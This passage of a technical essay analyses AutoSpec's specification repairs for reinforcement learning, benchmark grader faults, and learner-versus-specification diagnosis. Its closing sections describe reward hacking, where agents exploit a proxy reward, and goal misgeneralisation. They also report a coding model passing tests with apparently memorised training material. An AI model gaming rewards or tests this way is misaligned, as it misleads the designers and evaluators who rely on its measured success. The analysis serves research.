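|---|---|---|
| 1 | SeqRefine, which combines ReachRefine and AvoidRefine | The edge's target region and safe set |
| 2 | AddRefine | Adds a waypoint that splits the edge in two |
| 3 | PastRefine | Adds a smaller version of the start region and moves the edge there |
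| 4 | OrRefine | Adds a detour through another region in the graph |

SeqRefine changes only the labels, which are the sets of states attached to nodes and edges, while the other three change the graph itself. Trying SeqRefine first therefore keeps the writer's plan intact where possible. It also takes the least training to test, because it needs only one new policy.

For example, if p is 0.9 in the specification with the pit in MID, AutoSpec has to repair MID → GOAL because that edge succeeds in only 45% of runs. SeqRefine and AddRefine leave the pit among the starting states, so neither can raise the edge's success rate above 50%, and AutoSpec rejects both. PastRefine then removes the pit from MID. If the new edge succeeds in 93% of runs, AutoSpec keeps the repair, and the learner trains a policy from START to the smaller region.

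Accepting the first repair that passes can leave the real fault in place. Suppose that p is 0.8, only 15% of arrivals are in the pit, and the policy succeeds in 88% of runs from everywhere else. The edge then has a success rate of 75%. A waypoint that raises the 88% to 97% brings the edge to 82%, so AutoSpec accepts it and never tries PastRefine, and the pit stays in MID.

The threshold also applies to each edge separately. If a path has four edges and each succeeds in 90% of runs, the whole task succeeds in only about 66% of runs (0.9⁴). A user who wants 90% overall on such a path must set the threshold to about 0.974.

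### Why the repairs are sound

A repair is sound if it produces a refinement, meaning that every run that satisfies the new specification also satisfies the old one. A run satisfies a SpectRL formula exactly when it follows a path through the abstract graph, so it is enough to show that every run that follows a path through the repaired graph also follows one through the original. Let u → u′ be the failing edge and C its safe set.

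Under SeqRefine, the run reaches the new target without leaving the new safe set. The new target and safe set are subsets of the old ones, so the run also completes the old edge. The next leg begins in the new target, which lies within that leg's original starting region.

**AddRefine.** The run goes from u to the waypoint and then to u′, staying inside C on both legs, so it is also a run from u to u′ inside C.

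In **PastRefine**, the run enters the smaller start region through a copy of an edge that used to lead to u. The smaller region is part of u, so the run has also completed the original incoming edge. It then continues to the same target inside the same safe set.

**OrRefine.** Let v be the region on the detour, and D the safe set of the existing edge v → u′. The repair gives the new edge u → v the safe set C, and restricts the safe set of v → u′ to states in both C and D. A run that takes the detour therefore goes from u to u′ without leaving C, which is all the original edge required. A run that reaches v some other way still stays inside D from v to u′.

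A sequence of sound repairs is also sound. If the second specification refines the first and the third refines the second, the third also refines the first, and the same reasoning applies to any number of repairs.

Ambadkar and colleagues give much the same argument for the first three repairs, but their argument for OrRefine is incomplete. They point out that the detour uses only regions from the original graph and an existing last edge, and that the new edge keeps the old safety limits. These facts don't rule out runs that violate the original specification. Suppose the route through MID1 may use the west corridor but not the ramp, and the route through MID2 may use the ramp but not the corridor. A run that takes the corridor to MID1, goes on to MID2 and then drives up the ramp to GOAL breaks the limits of both routes. If MID2 → GOAL kept its old safe set, the repaired graph would accept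 this run. The algorithm prevents this by shrinking that safe set, so the theorem holds, although the published proof doesn't use this step.

The pseudocode leaves two other details open. PastRefine returns only the sampled starting states on the good side of the dividing line. A robot with continuous coordinates would almost never hit one of those points exactly, so the new region must be meant to include everything on that side. It must also stay inside the old region, or the proof fails. OrRefine can create a loop. If a graph has the edges START → MID, MID → GOAL and START → GOAL, then START is another region that leads to GOAL, and repairing MID → GOAL would add an edge from MID back to START. Abstract graphs may not contain loops, so the program needs a check that the pseudocode omits.

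### Why the ceiling cannot rise

Write φ for the original specification and φ′ for a refinement of it. Every run that satisfies φ′ satisfies φ, so for any policy π,

P(a run under π satisfies φ′) ≤ P(a run under π satisfies φ).

This also holds for the best policy for φ′, so the highest achievable satisfaction probability cannot rise. A repair never adds permitted behaviour, so it can help only by making a good policy easier to learn.

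Suppose the best policy for the original specification succeeds in 95% of runs, but the learner finds one that succeeds in 40%. After a repair, the best possible policy succeeds in 90% of runs, and the learner finds one that succeeds in 80%. The repair lowers the best possible success rate by 5 points, but the learner was far below that rate anyway, and its own success rate rises by 40 points.

Sometimes a specification can be repaired without any loss in performance. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, proves that a policy that satisfies the stricter of two specifications with probability 1 is optimal for both, because it also satisfies the looser one with probability 1 and no policy can exceed that probability. The result holds for a reward of one point for success and for a version of that reward with potential-based shaping.

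Bacchiani uses this theorem to warn about comparing policies trained on the two specifications. If both learners succeed every time but behave differently, the difference may only reflect which of several equally good policies each one learned. The warning applies less to AutoSpec, where the policies differ in how often they succeed. It would matter if someone claimed that adding a forbidden area had taught an already successful agent to take a safer route.

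The inequality also suggests that it is fairer to measure the benefit by scoring both policies on the original formula. A run that misses an added waypoint and still reaches GOAL safely fails the repaired specification but satisfies the original. With the same starting states, a policy's success rate on the repaired specification can therefore be lower than its success rate on the task the user wrote down, but never higher.

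### Sound but useless

Any specification that no run can satisfy counts as a refinement, including the repair that closed all three doors. So if START and GOAL do not overlap, a program that always returned "reach GOAL without ever leaving START" would be sound.

AutoSpec's threshold excludes such repairs, because no policy could pass the test in step 3. But the test measures success on the repaired edge, and a repair can improve one edge while making the whole task harder. In the example with the pit, suppose PastRefine keeps only a thin strip of MID next to the door to GOAL. From the strip, the agent reaches GOAL in 99% of runs, so the repair passes. But if the agent can reach the strip in only 20% of runs, the whole task now succeeds in about 20% of runs, down from about 43% before the repair.

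AutoSpec might then try to repair the edge from START to the strip. It could not restore the old region, because its repairs only tighten the specification. One safeguard would be to measure the whole task's success rate before and after each repair and undo the repair if the rate falls. The published algorithm doesn't include this check.

### A hundred rooms at random

The largest test of the full loop uses a building of 100 rooms. The agent must go from START through either of two regions to a central region, then through either of two more to GOAL. The graph has eight edges, and each path through it has four. On one fixed layout, AutoSpec raised DiRL's success rate from almost 0% to about 60%. It used ReachRefine to cut an unreachable part out of an early region, PastRefine to refine the central region, and OrRefine to find another route where the direct path failed.

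Ambadkar and colleagues then repeated the test on their five random maps, which also vary the positions of the regions. The main text and the appendix give different results:

| | DiRL alone | DiRL with AutoSpec |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task, main text | about 20% | about 60% |
| Whole task, appendix | "low" | about 50% |
| Difficult edges, main text | under 20% | over 90% |
| Edge out of the central region, appendix | 10–15% | 50–70% |
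| Running time | about 240 seconds | 390 ± 42 seconds |

The appendix's figures are more consistent with each other. The agent reaches the central region in over 90% of runs. If it then gets through the difficult edge in 60% and completes the last one in 95%, the whole task succeeds in 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.95, or about 51%. With 90% on the difficult edge, the product would be about 77%, well above either reported figure. This is a rough check because the difficult edge appeared on only four of the five maps, but 50% looks like the safer number.

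Even 50% is a large improvement on 20%. But the experiment used only five maps, with one training seed each, so a good result on a map could be due to an easy map or a lucky training run.

The repaired version also had more training. The eight original edges took 240 seconds, or about 30 seconds each. The extra 150 seconds would be enough for five more edges, which is consistent with the four to seven that Ambadkar and colleagues report per map. They did not report how DiRL would have performed on the original graph with the same 60% more time. Their learning curves for DiRL compare 80,000 steps with 100,000, an increase of only 25%.

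Rejected repairs should also take time. An edge that goes through all four repairs needs at least six new policies: one for SeqRefine, two for AddRefine, one for PastRefine and two for OrRefine. Four to seven extra policies per map leave room for few rejected attempts, so either most repairs worked the first time or the reported time leaves out the ones that failed.

As in the nine-room tests, AutoSpec kept repairs that fell short of its 0.99 threshold. The repaired edge out of the central region reached 70% at best. The program may have kept any repair that improved the edge, or the best of the four, but neither rule appears in the paper. This matters because the threshold is the only part of the algorithm that guards against sound but useless repairs.

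### Does undecidability explain the missed repairs?

AutoSpec can fail to find a good repair when one exists. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable because, for general continuous environments or programs that can carry out any computation, no algorithm can always decide whether a given policy reaches a region with probability at least p. They conclude that no refinement method can be both sound and complete, where complete means that it finds a satisfactory refinement whenever one exists.

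The result they cite comes from Kaminski and Katoen (2015), *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, which studies programs with coin tosses, loops and variables that can grow without limit. One can approximate from below the probability that such a program halts by running every possible sequence of coin tosses for k steps, adding up the probabilities of those that have halted, and increasing k. The total might be 0.7 after ten steps and 0.8 after a thousand. But the remaining 0.2 may belong to runs that halt later or never halt, and in general no computation gives upper bounds that converge to the true value. Kaminski and Katoen prove that deciding whether a program halts with probability 1 is even harder than the ordinary halting problem.

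This difficulty arises only when runs have no length limit, and AutoSpec, according to its appendix, works only on finite trajectories. If the limit is 200 steps, every run has either succeeded or failed by step 200. About 18,500 test runs are then enough to estimate a policy's success rate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence. Sampling can't determine whether a policy meets the threshold if its true success rate is exactly at the threshold, but that rarely matters to a user.

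In a finite environment with known transition probabilities, one can calculate the best possible satisfaction probability exactly, even without a time limit. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) recalls the standard result that a linear program finds the highest probability of reaching a target in polynomial time. The program has one unknown x(s) for each state s. It sets x to 1 at the target, requires every x(s) to be at least 0, and requires for every other state s and every action a that

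x(s) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × x(s′), summed over the next states s′.

The smallest numbers that meet these conditions are the best achievable probabilities. If the agent can choose between a door that leads to GOAL with probability 0.36 and a detour that leads there with probability 0.74, then x must be at least 0.36 and at least 0.74. The smallest such value is 0.74, the probability of reaching GOAL by the better choice.

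A task with several stages needs some memory in the state. *Parameter-Independent Strategies for pMDPs via POMDPs* (2018) describes the general method of combining the environment with an automaton for the formula, which turns the task into a reachability problem. For START → MID → GOAL on a floor of 900 cells, the memory only has to record whether the agent has been to MID. This gives 1,800 states and, with four moves, about 7,200 inequalities, a small problem for a modern solver. According to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), value iteration, which improves its estimates step by step, is often efficient in practice. With a fixed time limit, one can also work backwards from the last step. Bacchiani uses this method to compare every learned policy with the exact optimum.

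These calculations also show whether a satisfactory refinement exists. One exists exactly when some policy satisfies the original specification with probability at least p. If there is such a policy, the original qualifies, because every specification is a refinement of itself. Conversely, a policy that satisfies a refinement with probability at least p satisfies the original at least as often. A computer can decide whether such a policy exists when the environment is known and finite.

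An AutoSpec user only needs a refinement that a particular learner can master within its training budget. One can test any single candidate, because training always ends after a fixed number of steps, but there are too many candidates to test them all. A floor with 900 cells has 2⁹⁰⁰ possible regions, and AutoSpec tries one convex hull or one dividing line at a time. In practice, according to the appendix, AutoSpec may also find no repair when the current policy hardly ever succeeds, and any repair it does find may not be the best available, since the bounds of the new regions may not be as tight as possible.

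The undecidability result is correct for the programs it covers, but it doesn't explain these failures. More varied shapes, a different order of repairs or better exploration could let AutoSpec find repairs it now misses. In an unknown environment, the limits on learning from samples still apply.

### Counterexamples in program verification

In *AutoSpec*, an early account of the project, Ambadkar (2024) describes the strategy as inspired by counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a method for proving that a program or circuit has a given property. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues developed CEGAR in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) because real designs have too many states to check one by one.

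Their example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The property to prove is that the light always turns red again. To save effort, the program first merges green and yellow into a single state called "go". It then works in a loop:

1. Check the property on the simplified model. Since green can lead to yellow, "go" can lead to "go", and the model allows the light to stay on "go" forever.
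2. Check whether this counterexample can happen in the real design. It cannot, because yellow always leads to red. Such a counterexample is called spurious.
3. Split the merged state so that the spurious run disappears, and check again. With green and yellow apart, the property holds.

If the counterexample in step 2 had been real, the program would have reported an error in the design. In a test on a Fujitsu circuit design with about 10,000 lines of code, the method found a subtle error after three refinements. Two other versions of the checking software could not verify the design.

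Like CEGAR, AutoSpec refines in a loop, but it makes the specification stricter for a fixed environment instead of making the model more detailed for a fixed property. An AutoSpec refinement that cuts too much out of a region can therefore remove good ways of doing the task. In CEGAR, splitting too many states only makes the check slower, because the simplified model always includes everything the real system can do.

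AutoSpec also has weaker evidence than CEGAR, which has the full design and so can establish whether a counterexample is spurious. AutoSpec's failed runs are real, but they don't show whether a better policy would have succeeded from the same place. AutoSpec treats a failure as evidence against the region or the route, even if the policy only needed more training.

CEGAR is also guaranteed to end with a proof or a real counterexample for finite designs and an important class of properties, as Clarke and colleagues prove. Each refinement splits at least one merged state, and a finite design has only finitely many states to separate. AutoSpec has no comparable guarantee. After AvoidRefine excludes one place where the agent crashes, the new policy may crash somewhere else, and in a continuous space the program could keep removing small areas indefinitely.

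Finding the best refinement is hard in both settings. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the coarsest split that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their program instead uses a faster method that may split more than necessary.

### Related work in 2026

Later work by Krsmanović and Finkbeiner covers parts of the same loop. It uses one tree-shaped formula to state the task, calculate the reward, divide training into stages and diagnose failed runs. The diagnosis serves a similar purpose to AutoSpec's search for a failing edge. However, their framework uses the structure of the original formula to guide training, whereas AutoSpec changes the formula.

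Bacchiani examines successful policies and tests whether a clause of the specification made any difference to a successful run. In one of his examples, an agent that enters a certain square must later visit a reset point. An agent that never enters the square satisfies this clause without resetting anything. To detect this, the method makes the reset impossible in the formula and checks whether the same run would still succeed. A similar test could show whether a repaired policy ever depends on a part of the specification that matters to the user, or whether the repair has made the agent avoid every situation where that part applies.

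AutoSpec cannot yet handle tasks that never end, such as repeatedly returning to a charger. Ambadkar and colleagues suggest splitting such a task into a finite opening and a cycle that the agent repeats. The existing repairs could work on the opening, but recognising failure in the cycle would require a new method, because no finite run can show that the agent will never return to the charger.

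## Telling a specification failure from an algorithm failure

Suppose DiRL trains on START → MID → GOAL in the nine-room building, and its policies satisfy the specification in 12% of runs. You can't tell from that result alone whether to redraw the regions, switch algorithms or train for longer. Either a careless specification or a weak learner could produce a rate this low on its own. The building may also be so hazardous that no policy does better.

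A successful repair doesn't prove that the specification was at fault either. If a redrawn MID raises the success rate to 80%, a stronger learner might have reached 80% with the old MID.

### A bad specification or a bad match?

One view is that a specification is at fault if changing only the specification turns failure into success. On this view, a pit inside MID is a drawing mistake, because anyone who knew about the pit would have drawn the region differently, whatever algorithm was used.

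The other view is that a specification can only be too coarse for a particular learner. The pit is a problem only for a learner that, like DiRL, trains the first leg separately. A learner that explores at random will almost never open the twenty-step lock, but one that seeks out untried actions can open it easily. Even Ambadkar and colleagues define coarseness in terms of what learning algorithms can do with a specification.

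A strong argument supports the second view. A refinement cannot raise the best achievable satisfaction probability, so a learner that always found the best policy would gain nothing from one. Whenever AutoSpec improves a result, the learner must have fallen short on the original task.

But every real learner has limits, and many learners share the same limits. If every method that trains leg by leg fails because of a pit in MID, redrawing the region is much easier than inventing a new method. The two views therefore often lead to the same action, and differ mainly in their predictions about other learners.

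### When the best reward is not the goal

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, made the relation between goal and learner precise. They separate the designer's standard, a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole history, from the reward r that the agent learns from. The optimal reward problem is to find, for a given agent A,

r* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)],

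where h is the history that results when A learns with r in an environment drawn at random from some set. Since h depends on A, a different learning algorithm can have a different optimal reward.

The optimal reward never does worse than rewarding fitness directly, because that is one of the options. To see whether it does better, Singh and colleagues simulated an animal in a small grid with two boxes. A closed box always contains food, but the food escapes unless the animal eats it in the step after opening the box. Fitness is the number of meals. They tried about 54,000 reward functions with Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm.

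The best reward function also gave a small reward for opening a box. With it, the animal learned to run back and forth and eat from both boxes. With the best reward function that rewarded only eating, it mostly waited beside one box for the lid to close again. Each life lasted only 10,000 steps, and the extra reward helped the animal learn a good routine within that time.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the agent's limits directly. A simulated bird looks for a worm at the end of one of three corridors, and whenever it eats the worm, another appears in a different corridor. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead:

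- With no planning at all, it moves at random and the reward makes no difference.
- With eight steps or more, it can plan a route to the worm from anywhere, and a reward for eating worms is already optimal.
- In between, an extra reward for actions it has not taken recently helps, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning.

In a second version, the bird can plan as far ahead as it likes but sees the worm only when standing on it. It also can't remember which corridors it has just searched. The published rates correspond to these totals over 200,000 steps:

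| Agent | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 1,200 |
| Reward for eating worms only | about 2 |
| Tuned reward | 14,900 |
| Keeps track of where it has searched | 23,060 |

The tuned reward gives 0.147 for a worm and 0.989 × (1 − 1/c) for an action that the bird last took in the same situation c steps ago. Repeating an action after two steps therefore earns more than three times as much as a worm. This reward badly misstates what the designer wants, but it keeps a forgetful bird searching.

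A reward for eating worms states the goal correctly, but the bird does worse with it than by moving at random. Changing the reward or giving the bird a better memory fixes most of the problem, as one would expect if the fault lies in the match between reward and agent. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from a reward separate from the goal. However, they found the tuned rewards by simulating many agents in the same environments, and the totals above do not account for that search.

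A good reward can also change as the learner improves. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a scheme that recalculates the reward after each update. It first penalises only the worst action and rewards all the others equally. Once the learner has dropped that action, the scheme penalises the second worst as well, and so on.

### How LSTS chooses what to practise

The clearest evidence that the learner matters comes from comparing DiRL with LSTS. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shukla, Wright and colleagues, 2024) presents LSTS, which is designed to avoid a weakness of DiRL. DiRL trains each edge for a number of steps that the user sets in advance, even if the agent makes no progress on that edge.

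Their example is a grid in which the agent has to fetch either of two keys, open a door and reach a goal, avoiding lava throughout. LSTS works as follows:

1. Make the edges out of START active. Here they lead to the two keys.
2. Pick an active edge, usually the one with the highest score Q but sometimes one at random.
3. Train a policy on that edge for a short burst, far too short to master it.
4. Update the score to αg + (1 − α)Q, where g is the average return during the burst. With α = 0.2, a score of 0.3 and a burst that averages 0.8, the new score is 0.4.
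5. When an edge's success rate passes a threshold and its returns have levelled off, stop training it. Drop any edges that would only provide another way to the same region, and make the edges out of that region active.

The second key is closer to the door. Once the agent can fetch that key and open the door, LSTS stops practising the route from the first key.

Shukla and colleagues then kept the task fixed and changed the learner. All the methods used PPO, with ten trials each:

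| Learner | Steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| LSTS | 2.7 million | 96% |
| DiRL | 5.5 million | 94% |
| QRM, which learns separate values for each stage of the task | 50 million | 5% |
| GSRS, which rewards progress through the stages | 50 million | 0% |
| TSCL, which picks promising subtasks without using the formula | 50 million | 0% |
| PPO alone | 50 million | 0% |

Someone who had tried only the last four methods might have concluded that the task was too hard or the specification was bad. But the methods also differ in how they use the formula and turn it into rewards, so the results in the table don't reflect learning ability alone.

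### The same repair with two learners

Ambadkar and colleagues got the opposite ranking in their fixed 100-room building. In the table, M3 is the central region, and M4 and M5 are the two alternative regions between it and GOAL.

| Learner | Original specification | With AutoSpec |
|---|---|---|
| DiRL | near 0% | about 60% |
| LSTS | 0% on the edges to M4, M5 and GOAL | no repair found for those edges |

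The first row shows that the specification matters, since the learner is the same in both columns. The second row shows that the repair method depends on the learner. Both learners failed on the original task, but DiRL's failed attempts included enough partial successes for AutoSpec to use. Ambadkar and colleagues conclude that DiRL explores each edge thoroughly, while LSTS spreads its effort too thinly.

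That explanation doesn't quite fit LSTS as Shukla and colleagues published it, because the algorithm activates an edge only after the agent has mastered a path to the edge's starting region. Ambadkar and colleagues do not report what success rate counted as mastery in their experiment. If it was 0.99, the same as AutoSpec's threshold, LSTS may never have started training the edges out of M3. The 0% would then reflect a strict threshold rather than too little exploration.

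An experiment missing from the published results would help to separate the explanations. AutoSpec could repair the specification using DiRL's runs, and LSTS could then train on the repaired version. If LSTS succeeded, that would mean the original specification was too coarse for both learners. If it still failed, that would mean LSTS has a problem in this building that the repair doesn't address.

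### Was it the repair or the extra training?

The comparison also does not control for AutoSpec's extra training time. On the random maps, DiRL's success rate stayed at about 20% across the two training lengths tested, which suggests a little more training would not have closed the gap. But some learners improve abruptly after a long plateau, so this is weak evidence about a much longer run.

Repeated attempts can cause a similar problem. AutoSpec trains new policies for each repair it tries. Suppose one training run in five happens to find a good policy for an edge. A program that makes six attempts and keeps the best has a 74% chance of finding a good policy (1 − 0.8⁶), even if the specification never changes.

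A fair test would therefore give DiRL the same total number of steps and the same number of fresh starts on the original specification. A randomly placed waypoint would be another useful control. If it helped as much as AutoSpec's waypoint, the benefit would come from having two policies instead of one.

### Six tests

Several tests can narrow down the cause of a failure. The table shows what each result suggests.

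| Test | High success rate | Low success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan with a known model | The task is solvable | No learner can do better on this task |
| Run a hand-written policy | The task is solvable | Inconclusive, since the policy may be poor |
| Start close to the goal | The reward and learner work at short range | There may be a bug in the reward, the predicates or the learner |
| Change only the learner | The old learner was holding back the result | The specification may be at fault, or both learners share a weakness |
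| Change only the specification | The old specification was too coarse for this learner | The repair was wrong, or the fault lies elsewhere |
| Measure each edge separately | The edge is probably sound | The fault is in this edge or in the states where it starts |

Take the failing task from the start of this section, with a target of 80%. All the numbers below are invented.

The START → MID edge succeeds in 96% of runs and the MID → GOAL edge in 12.5%, which gives the overall 12%, so the second edge is the one to investigate. If both edges had succeeded in about 35% of runs, the overall rate would also be 12%, but a general problem such as a bad learning rate would be more likely.

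**A known model.** The engineer divides the floor into cells, estimates the transition probabilities from the simulator and uses value iteration to compute the best policy for the whole task. Its calculated success rate is 91%, so the task is solvable, provided the cells are small enough to represent the building accurately.

The engineer repeats the calculation for MID → GOAL alone, starting from the states where the first policy arrives. The best possible success rate is 93%. If half the arrivals were in a pit, the rate could not exceed 50%, so this rules out a serious trap in MID. Finally, the engineer plans for the reward that the learner receives and scores the resulting policy with the formula. The policy succeeds in 92% of runs from the same states, so translating the formula into a reward isn't the cause.

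**A hand-written policy.** A short script drives the robot to MID, then along a wall and through a wide door to GOAL, and succeeds in 84% of runs. With a real robot and no model, this would be the easiest way to show that the task is solvable. The script also checks the formula, because if the robot had visibly completed the task but the program had recorded a failure, one of the predicates would be wrong.

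**Starting close to GOAL.** The engineer trains new policies from several starting distances. They succeed in 97% of runs from 5 steps away, 86% from 20, 47% from 40 and 13% from 60, which is roughly the distance from MID. The gradual decline suggests that the untrained agent rarely reaches GOAL from further away. A sudden drop at one point would have suggested a hazard there, such as a narrow door.

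A learner with better exploration reaches 31% on the edge with the same number of steps. With ten times as many steps, it reaches 88%, and the whole task succeeds in about 84% of runs.

To test a different specification, the engineer goes back to the old learner and adds a waypoint at the wide door, splitting the original number of training steps between the two new legs. When scored on the original formula, the learner now completes the edge in 85% of runs and the whole task in about 82%.

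Adding the waypoint and improving exploration both meet the target. The tests have ruled out an unsolvable task, a trap and a faulty reward, but they don't show that the failure is due to the specification alone or the learner alone. The choice between the two changes depends on what each requires and whether it would help elsewhere. The waypoint needs no additional training, but someone has to know where the door is, and it helps only with this task. Better exploration takes ten times as many steps here but could help with other tasks too.

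### Rewards fitted to one algorithm

Changing only the learner can be misleading if the designer tuned the reward for the old learner. Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), using a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

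The researchers trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. They then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A smaller test with 107 rewards and four algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

One reward led to a total score of 232,055 over 5,000 training runs with the DDQN algorithm, but only 107 with A2C. These were averages of ten trials, and the example was picked because the gap was so large. In 30 further trials the gap was smaller but still large, with averages of about 139,000 and 15,000. An engineer who switched from DDQN to A2C without changing the reward could easily misjudge whether the reward or the algorithm was at fault.

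Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to train an agent on this task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfitted it, meaning that one of their discarded rewards scored at least 20,000 points more with one of three standard algorithms. But 20,000 points over 5,000 runs is only four steps per run, and the DDQN average above changed by more than 90,000 points when the researchers repeated the experiment. Some of the 15 cases may therefore be due to chance.

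Booth and colleagues' other main finding comes from value iteration, which avoids the noise of training. They used it to find the best policy for each submitted reward, and compared that policy's score with the score of the best policy for the true goal. For 53% of the participants, the reward led to a worse policy in at least some layouts, a problem no learning algorithm can fix.

One recommendation is to define the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Training an agent on a refined specification and scoring it on the original follows the same principle.

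### Graders that reject correct answers

The measurement can also be wrong. In programming tasks for language models, automatic tests serve as the specification, and a correct program can fail badly written tests.

SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a problem description and the existing code, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the problems.

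OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems, or 82 of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name failed.
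- In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description mentioned a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The audit selected problems that were hard for o3, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole collection. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16.4% of it. If nobody could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a model at 80.9% could gain at most 2.7 points. However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI found signs that the model had seen some of the material in training. In one case, the model recalled in its reasoning a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't.

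Running a known solution is not enough to find such faults. The project's own fix passes the tests because its developers wrote the tests to go with it. A better check is to have another programmer solve the problem from the description alone and see whether that solution passes the tests.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of these have tests that are too weak rather than too strict, so incomplete solutions pass. The best models had reached 80.3%, so even if they solved every sound task, at least ten percentage points must have come from broken ones. A faulty grader can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it is.

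### Failures with a high success rate

A coarse specification leads to a low measured success rate. Two other kinds of failure can occur when the measured rate is high.

In reward hacking, the agent learns the stated goal, but the stated goal isn't what the designer meant. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes this more generally as optimising a proxy that only approximates the designer's preferences. One participant in the study by Booth and colleagues set the rewards by ranking how good each state was, and gave the agent 0.3 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under these rewards is to stay at the water and keep drinking. In the boxes experiment, some rewards similarly made the animal open boxes so eagerly that it didn't take the time to eat.

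Waypoints and more training don't help here, because the agent is already doing well by the specification it was given. The designer has to correct the specification. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about the true goal instead of taking it literally. Sound refinements are less risky than freely chosen rewards because, if the original formula expresses what its writer meant, no unacceptable run can satisfy the refined version.

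In goal misgeneralisation, the stated goal is correct and the agent does well in training, but it has learned a different goal that coincides with the stated one in the training environment. Suppose GOAL is always in the top-right room during training. The robot may learn to go to GOAL or to go to the top-right room, and both policies succeed equally often. If GOAL is moved to the top-left room, a robot following the second policy still drives skilfully to the top right. Detecting this requires testing the policy in buildings where GOAL is not in the top-right room. More training in the original building does not favour the correct policy.
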